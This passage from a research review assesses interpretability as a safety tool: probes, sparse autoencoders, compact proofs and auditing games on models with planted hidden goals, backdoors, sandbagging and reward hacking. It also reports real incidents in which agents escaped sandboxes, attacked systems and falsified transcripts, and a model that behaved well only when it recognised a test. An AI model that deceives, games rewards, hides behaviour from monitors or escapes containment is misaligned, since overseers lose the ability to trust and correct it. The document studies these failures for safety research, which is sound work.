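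Nanda agrees that behavioural tests are flawed but thinks this argument leaves out equally serious flaws in interpretability. Researchers miss things and have no ground truth to check their explanations against. Models seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules as well as cleaner mechanisms. An advanced model might also learn to hide its computations from the tools. He is more hopeful about finding evidence of misalignment than about showing that there is none, since a failed search is only weak evidence that misalignment is absent.

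He still wants interpretability among the defences, because an unreliable check is useful if it makes different mistakes from the others. In the example above, passing two independent checks that each catch 50% of hidden goals would lower the probability of a hidden goal to about 0.6%. If both checks missed the same models, the probability would stay near 1.1%.

Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, could act as a first check that sends suspicious cases to slower ones. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to them. Researchers could also use interpretability to make a model less aware that it is being tested, or to find possible explanations for strange behaviour that they then test in other ways.

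His pessimism is mainly about highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, where "highly reliable" means perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is more optimistic about earlier systems, and doesn't think he can predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

One commenter suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and exclude anything harmful that might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for roughly 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they address. Nanda added that a reconstruction made of learned features can preserve unexplained behaviour, for example in the features' exact activation values. He thought running only the understood part could help if anyone could make it work.

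Another commenter argued that developers only need to know whether deception is rising or falling between model generations. That is easier than listing every mechanism, but the comparison works only if about the same share of deception is caught in each generation. If newer models hide deception better, deception will seem to fall.

A safe model and a dangerous one could behave identically in every behavioural test. That possibility is a good reason to look inside models, but it doesn't make the internal evidence reliable.

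Experience with a real safety case also suggests that developers need to combine several kinds of evidence. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The usual approach has three separate arguments: the model isn't capable of serious harm, it is aligned, or other safeguards can control it. Bowman found this approach inadequate for current models.

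### Is the mechanistic programme misguided?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that mechanistic interpretability starts at the wrong level. A large model is a complex system whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections. They doubt that tracing individual neurons will work any better than forecasting the weather by following every molecule.

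They also see a conflict between completeness and brevity. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could explain its behaviour, they argue, it should be possible to make the model much smaller. A short explanation will therefore tend to leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those cases are often the dangerous ones.

Their essay in AI Frontiers also lists disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most, barely changed when researchers set some layers to random values. A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset but responded to different kinds of sentences on another. The Chinchilla study took months and gave only a partial explanation. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

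They would put more resources into representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken those patterns to change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks has worked on this approach himself.

The argument about brevity is strong against explaining a whole model but much weaker against explaining a single incident, which doesn't require compressing terabytes into a paragraph. Short explanations don't always miss unusual cases, since researchers found one through the circuit for nested lists. The track record is mixed evidence about circuits because several of the disappointing methods didn't try to trace them.

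Potts (2025) responds to this kind of scepticism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He adds that interpretability has already improved models; for example, the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models.

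On safety, however, Potts conceded in August 2025 that he had no success story. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and changes to its training and system prompt fixed it. As far as the public knew, circuit analysis played no part. He said that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the longer term.

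Representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, may have the same trouble with transfer. When a commenter asked about it, Nanda said he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs in new generations of models.

### Limits that better tools would not remove

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more sympathetic to the programme but think it has inherent limits. They also set a stricter standard than the usual faithfulness score, requiring an explanation to match the model at each intermediate step as well as in its output.

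How closely a circuit has to match the model depends on what the circuit is used for. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, but a guarantee needs a much more precise one. "We understand this circuit" is therefore not yet a safety claim, because it leaves out how precise the understanding is and how that precision was measured.

Explanations also depend on the theory behind the method. For example, if a model represents something dangerous in a way that doesn't fit a sparse autoencoder's assumptions, the autoencoder may miss it.

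The third limit is that a circuit explains a model, but the system that acts in the world may also include tools, repeated sampling and other models. A group of AI agents could together cause harm that nobody could predict from a circuit in any one of them. Finally, accurate low-level explanations may not add up to a higher-level one, just as someone who understands particle physics doesn't automatically understand biology. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers could overcome this last limit.

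The programme also needs models to use concepts that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if it affects the model's computation but people could never understand it. Their principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that such concepts are not a serious obstacle. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, and the weak version that they can understand most of it. The paper leaves defining that class and arguing for the conjecture to future work.

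The weak version would be enough to explain many incidents, but not to show that no harmful mechanism exists, because one could be in the part that people can't understand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that people may come to understand some unfamiliar machine concepts with effort, good explanations and tools to extend their memory. If features that remain unexplained strongly affect a model's high-stakes decisions, developers have a reason to limit the model's use. Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest that knowing people cannot understand a highly advanced AI may be useful.

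### Turning an explanation into a proof

Compact proofs cover every possible input, including those nobody has tested. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

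The simplest proof is to run a model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works, but it would be infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts.

Gross and colleagues worked out how the tiny models do the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copies what it attends to. In a list containing 50 and 47, the 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as the 47. The order in which the numbers are listed hardly matters.

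This explanation shortens the proof in three steps:

1. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each number. A mixture of smaller numbers can therefore do no more harm than the worst of them would do alone.
2. So the proof can use simplified lists, containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the model is right on every simplified version of a list, it must also be right on the original.
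3. Instead of trying every order, the proof assumes the worst one.

The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Shorter "sub-cubic" proofs combine more cases and assume the worst case for each group.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
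| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but the shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy. The last two rows show how understanding the model helps. The averaging trick splits a component's effect into an average, which the proof can calculate, and a remainder, which it assumes is as bad as possible. The trick works well when the remainder is small, and the explanation identifies components that barely vary. It doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

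The guarantee can therefore test the explanation. Proofs that treated attention as depending only on a number's size gave tighter bounds for models that followed this rule more closely.

Unlike ordinary ablation, these proofs assume the worst possible values for the unexplained parts, and the worst cases add up quickly. Suppose the right answer leads by 5, and three unexplained parts can each raise or lower that lead by up to 2. These effects may mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for a loss of 6, so it can't certify the answer. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed essentially nothing. They expect this to be a serious obstacle in larger networks.

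Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare explanations of networks that learn abstract algebraic operations. Its new explanation gave bounds close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of the networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained and proved how an MLP computes its part of clock-style addition, a step missing from earlier work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for testing the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation, however it was produced.

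These proofs cover a whole set of inputs, unlike Hadad and colleagues' certificates, which cover ranges around particular images. But a minimum average accuracy doesn't rule out rare failures. The 95.3% guarantee would allow wrong answers on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million lists, and a hidden trigger might be a single list.

A proof also needs a formal definition of success, which is easy to write for "output the largest number" but which nobody has for "has no hidden goal". Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, which could make the method practical for larger models. But the result would no longer be a guarantee, and it would be least trustworthy on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety.

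## How have mechanistic methods done when tested on safety questions?

Mechanistic methods have had some success on safety questions, but circuits account for little of it. Tools that read a model's activations have helped investigators find planted behaviours and check real models before release. Most of these tools use single features, single neurons or one direction in the activations. Clever prompting often works as well or better. The best result from a circuit so far is a partial explanation of why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers when a user seems to want the information for something harmful.

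### Looking for a planted behaviour

The best-known test in which the experimenters knew the answer is a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the automated graders in its training would score highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

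The game can't show how much the internal evidence helped, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights. The successful teams also used prompting and searched the training data. The main internal tool was a sparse autoencoder, so the internal evidence came from single features rather than circuits.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent in *AuditBench*, because people who know the answer can't play the game again. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each one in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 56 models.

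The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This standard is lenient, but it is the same for every tool. The table shows some of the overall results.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | External | 58.0% |
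| User sampling with generated prompts | External | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | External | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Internal | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, outside the chat format. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and prefilling fixes the first words of its answer. All three worked well only when another model wrote a wide range of prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, they were no better than ordinary chat.

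Five of the tools used the model's activations, and none traced a circuit. One listed the learned features that were active on a set of standard questions. The logit lens applied the output matrix to a middle layer's activations to see which tokens scored highest. An activation oracle, a second language model, answered questions about the first model's activations. The other two added a steering vector, a direction in the activations, to make the model more honest or more likely to confess.

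Whether these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How they planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of the internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitating evasive answers | Within 1 point of ordinary chat |
| Documents | Also penalising confessions | 3.5 points worse |
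| Conversations | Also penalising confessions | 3.8 points worse |

The averages include honesty steering, which hurt performance almost everywhere. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads. On the models in the first row, honesty steering lowered performance by 11 points, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and the confession vector did best overall. Learned features and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

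Some of the external tools' advantage may come from how the behaviours were planted. Text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours in the first row's models, which had learned them from plain documents. On the hardest models, in the last row, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Learned features helped in some cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the features, which pointed it towards AI governance. But it found the behaviour in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the external tools.

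In other cases the agent had the right evidence but didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such evidence. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one could probably achieve higher success rates with the same tools.

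However, when Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran a game with models that deliberately underperformed, neither prompting nor simple internal methods could reliably identify them. Further training restored the models' full performance, but it also improved some honest models, so using it as a test could raise false alarms.

### How the test model's training affects the result

All these games depend on planted behaviours, and the training that plants them can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 80 small models from an earlier test suite. These models' chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and a judge could easily tell their written reasoning from the original's. Retraining them on pairs of better and worse answers repaired much of this damage.

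The damage seems to affect what internal tools can find. In a second suite of 19 models, the logit lens recovered more of the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool that does badly on a damaged model might therefore do better on an undamaged one.

The researchers then planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B, making its medical answers depend on a patient's gender, age or race. An AI auditor examined 163 versions of the model, with and without tools that use the model's internals. The tools were learned features, an honesty vector, and the Jacobian lens, which uses averaged gradients to estimate which words a layer's values will eventually make more likely. All three tools helped with the race bias. For the age bias, the honesty vector lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

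The effect of training damage was also less consistent here. The Jacobian lens showed more of the race bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40). There is no obvious way to correct for that. The auditor's success with chat alone closely followed how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (0.79), which made it much easier to predict.

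Tests on planted behaviours can also make tools that examine a model's internals look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations.

### Auditing with text or with neurons

Natural language autoencoders turn activations into text, as activation oracles do, but their training differs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

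On an auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines. They could succeed even without the training data that the winning teams had in the 2025 game. The tool describes one internal state but doesn't trace how the model produced it or what later components do with it, so it doesn't give a circuit.

Training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true. A language model is good at writing plausible text and could invent part of a description, as long as the rest is enough for the reconstruction. The researchers therefore checked their case studies by other means, such as changing the prompt.

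Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to find the ones behind the new behaviour. Their test models included some with backdoors, where a trigger sets off a planted behaviour, and some that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. The neurons they identified helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and fine-tuning appeared to reuse functions that neurons already had. The comparison needs the original model, which the developer will have but an outside auditor may not.

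### A circuit behind wrong answers

A harder test for interpretability is to explain a safety-related behaviour that nobody planted in the model. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tried this with "harm pressure" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent came before each question.

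Haiku would have scored about 50% by guessing and close to zero by deliberately choosing the wrong option every time. The result looks more like interference with its usual way of answering, though an average can't rule out deliberate wrong answers to some questions.

The researchers considered three explanations:

1. The harmful context changes which answer the model treats as correct. This is mostly wrong, because a learned feature for "correct answer" was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases.
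2. Attention heads select the correct answer, and a later component switches it. This is also wrong, because the heads that normally copy the correct answer forward often attended to the wrong option instead.
3. Refusal features stop those heads from attending to the correct answer. The evidence supports this one.

In normal use, a "need an answer" feature in a head's query matches the "correct answer" feature in the keys of earlier tokens and draws attention to the right option. Under harm pressure, a second query feature activates. Goel and colleagues call it "refuse and redirect" because it usually fires when the model declines a harmful request and offers something else. It interacts negatively with "harm detection" features in the keys, which pushes attention away from tokens that look harmful.

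An invented example shows how this can change the answer:

| Option | Match with "need an answer" | Penalty for looking harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | −5 | −1 |
| Wrong | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The wrong option wins with a total of 0, against −1 for the correct option. Switching off "refuse and redirect" removes both penalties, so the correct option wins by 4 to 1. Making the wrong option look more harmful, with a penalty of −4, lowers its total to −3, so the correct option wins with −1. Reducing the correct option's penalty to −2 should also work, because that option's total would rise to 2.

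In Haiku, the first intervention restored accuracy to 93%, recovering about 58 of the 67 correct answers that had been lost. The second restored accuracy to 81%. The third did not work consistently. Goel and colleagues suggest that many features may contribute to harm detection, in which case suppressing one would not be enough. They also found that "refuse and redirect" interacts with parts of the activations that their features don't describe.

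The 93% figure comes from steering a single feature, so by itself it doesn't show that the proposed circuit is right. A narrower test gives better evidence: steering the feature only where it enters the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same result, as expected if the effect runs through attention. Steering other features by the same amount would be a useful control.

This is good evidence that one refusal feature causes most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's errors on these questions. It doesn't show that the same mechanism operates when Haiku withholds information in a longer answer, or that newer Claude models work this way. Goel and colleagues did find that a feature for medical symptoms interacts with "refuse and redirect" in a similar way, which may help explain why the model sends people to a doctor instead of diagnosing them. The base model, before training as an assistant, scored 100%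 even with the harmful statements. Later training therefore contributes to the errors, but it may have either created the mechanism or only put an existing one to new use. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

Anthropic had less success using an attribution graph to trace an ordinary refusal. The researchers found a feature that seemed to drive the refusal, but the feature fired even more strongly on a harmless question about how to detect a bomb, which the model answered. When they traced back from features for harmful requests, they mostly reached error nodes and didn't identify the root cause.

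### Detecting harmful text and cheating

Detecting harm is easier than explaining it, and the comparison between internal methods is clearer for detection. Probes are classifiers trained on a model's raw activations from labelled examples. Researchers can also train a classifier on the values of learned features, hoping that cleaner inputs will make it more accurate or help it handle unfamiliar text.

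In 2024, Anthropic tested classifiers built on features for detecting text about bioweapons. They had an advantage over classifiers built on raw activations in a few situations, but they were more complicated, and raw activations were a strong baseline that might be preferable where performance matters most. Google DeepMind reported a more negative result in 2025. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than simple probes on raw activations at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

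In hindsight the result isn't very surprising. An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack. They can help a classifier by removing irrelevant detail, but a classifier that uses only the features misses any signal for harmful intent that ends up in the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

Neurons have done somewhat better than one might expect, given that they need no extra training. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for a topic, based on the text that activates them, automated descriptions of them, and the words their outputs promote. The neurons mostly beat searches for keywords or similar passages at detecting harmful text, but classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better still. The neurons also changed a model's behaviour about as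 well as trained steering methods.

A probe is usually the better choice when labelled examples exist. Features and neurons are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because a probe can't learn a category that no one has labelled. This fits the AuditBench case in which features suggested AI regulation as a topic to investigate.

Probes can sometimes detect behaviour quite unlike their training examples. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire looked for signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. The researchers averaged the model's activations on simple examples of cheating in code, then subtracted the average on honest examples to get a direction. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0). A new activation of (2.5, 4) would score 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5, which is closer to the cheating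 average's score of 6 than to the honest average's score of 2.

The direction also responded to ordinary text about cheating and gaming a metric, which suggests that it captures more than a quirk of the code examples. The probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases that language models missed when reading the written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a financial interest in the result.

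The test covered three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks, and Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. The category is broad, since Goodfire's examples include models reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions. When 96% of runs involve cheating, a monitor that flagged every run would be right 96% of the time. Rarer behaviour is harder to monitor because there are many more honest runs that could trigger false alarms.

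None of this required a circuit. The probe doesn't show how the model came to cheat or whether removing the signal would stop the cheating.

### Forgotten or only hidden?

Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Developers usually judge it by whether the model fails questions about the subject, but a model will also fail if it still has the facts but can't use them. In that case, further training or an unusual prompt might bring the facts back.

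Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They compared neurons before and after the training and found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods that generalised best used a mechanism that they liken to a backdoor.

This is a good use of internal evidence, because low accuracy looks the same in both cases.

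### Internal evidence in real audits

Anthropic has used evidence from models' internals to audit them before release. In its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it subtracted the direction for test awareness from the model's activations, which made the model act less as if it knew it was being tested. According to Google DeepMind, this raised the measured misalignment rate from 0% to roughly 8%. Some of the model's good behaviour may therefore have depended on recognising the test. The intervention might also have disturbed its behaviour in other ways, so the model wouldn't necessarily misbehave 8% of the time in normal use.

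In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another had worked, but that near-complete reverse-engineering had contributed nothing useful.

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions the autoencoders produced helped to diagnose several worrying behaviours. The descriptions also revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention it. A monitor that reads only the model's written reasoning would have missed these cases.

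OpenAI researchers used learned features to look for the source of a model's misaligned answers. They took 35 pairs of the model's answers, one aligned and one misaligned to the same prompt, and estimated how much each feature contributed to each answer. They kept the 100 features whose contributions differed most between the two. Many were related to misalignment. The highest-ranked was closest to the word "outrage", and others to "fraudulent" and "hacker". Because a feature can accompany a misaligned answer without causing it, the researchers tested causation separately.

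Investigators now also use internal evidence to study incidents after they happen. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into investigating recent incidents, including several cybersecurity incidents and one during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often need to know what the model was responding to when it acted. The amount of material is a problem for any slow method. Goodfire notes that Anthropic's investigation of the cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts, far too many for anyone to read an attribution graph for each.

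Other investigations have had to work without internal evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither OpenAI's report nor the evaluator METR's mentions interpretability. METR worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR couldn't query the main model involved. Internal records would have been useful because the written evidence was partly unreliable.

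### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main applications are monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and finding root causes of unwanted behaviour. It will also continue basic research on how models think and generalise.

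Written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning internally, monitors that read activations become more valuable, even if they don't show the underlying circuit.

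The new priorities correspond to the two easier kinds of safety claim: catching most cases of a behaviour and explaining a particular incident. Neither requires an account of the whole model, so the team no longer needs to produce one first. A circuit could still help explain an incident, as it did for harm pressure.

Tools that translate activations into text have made more progress than the attempt to explain models completely, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
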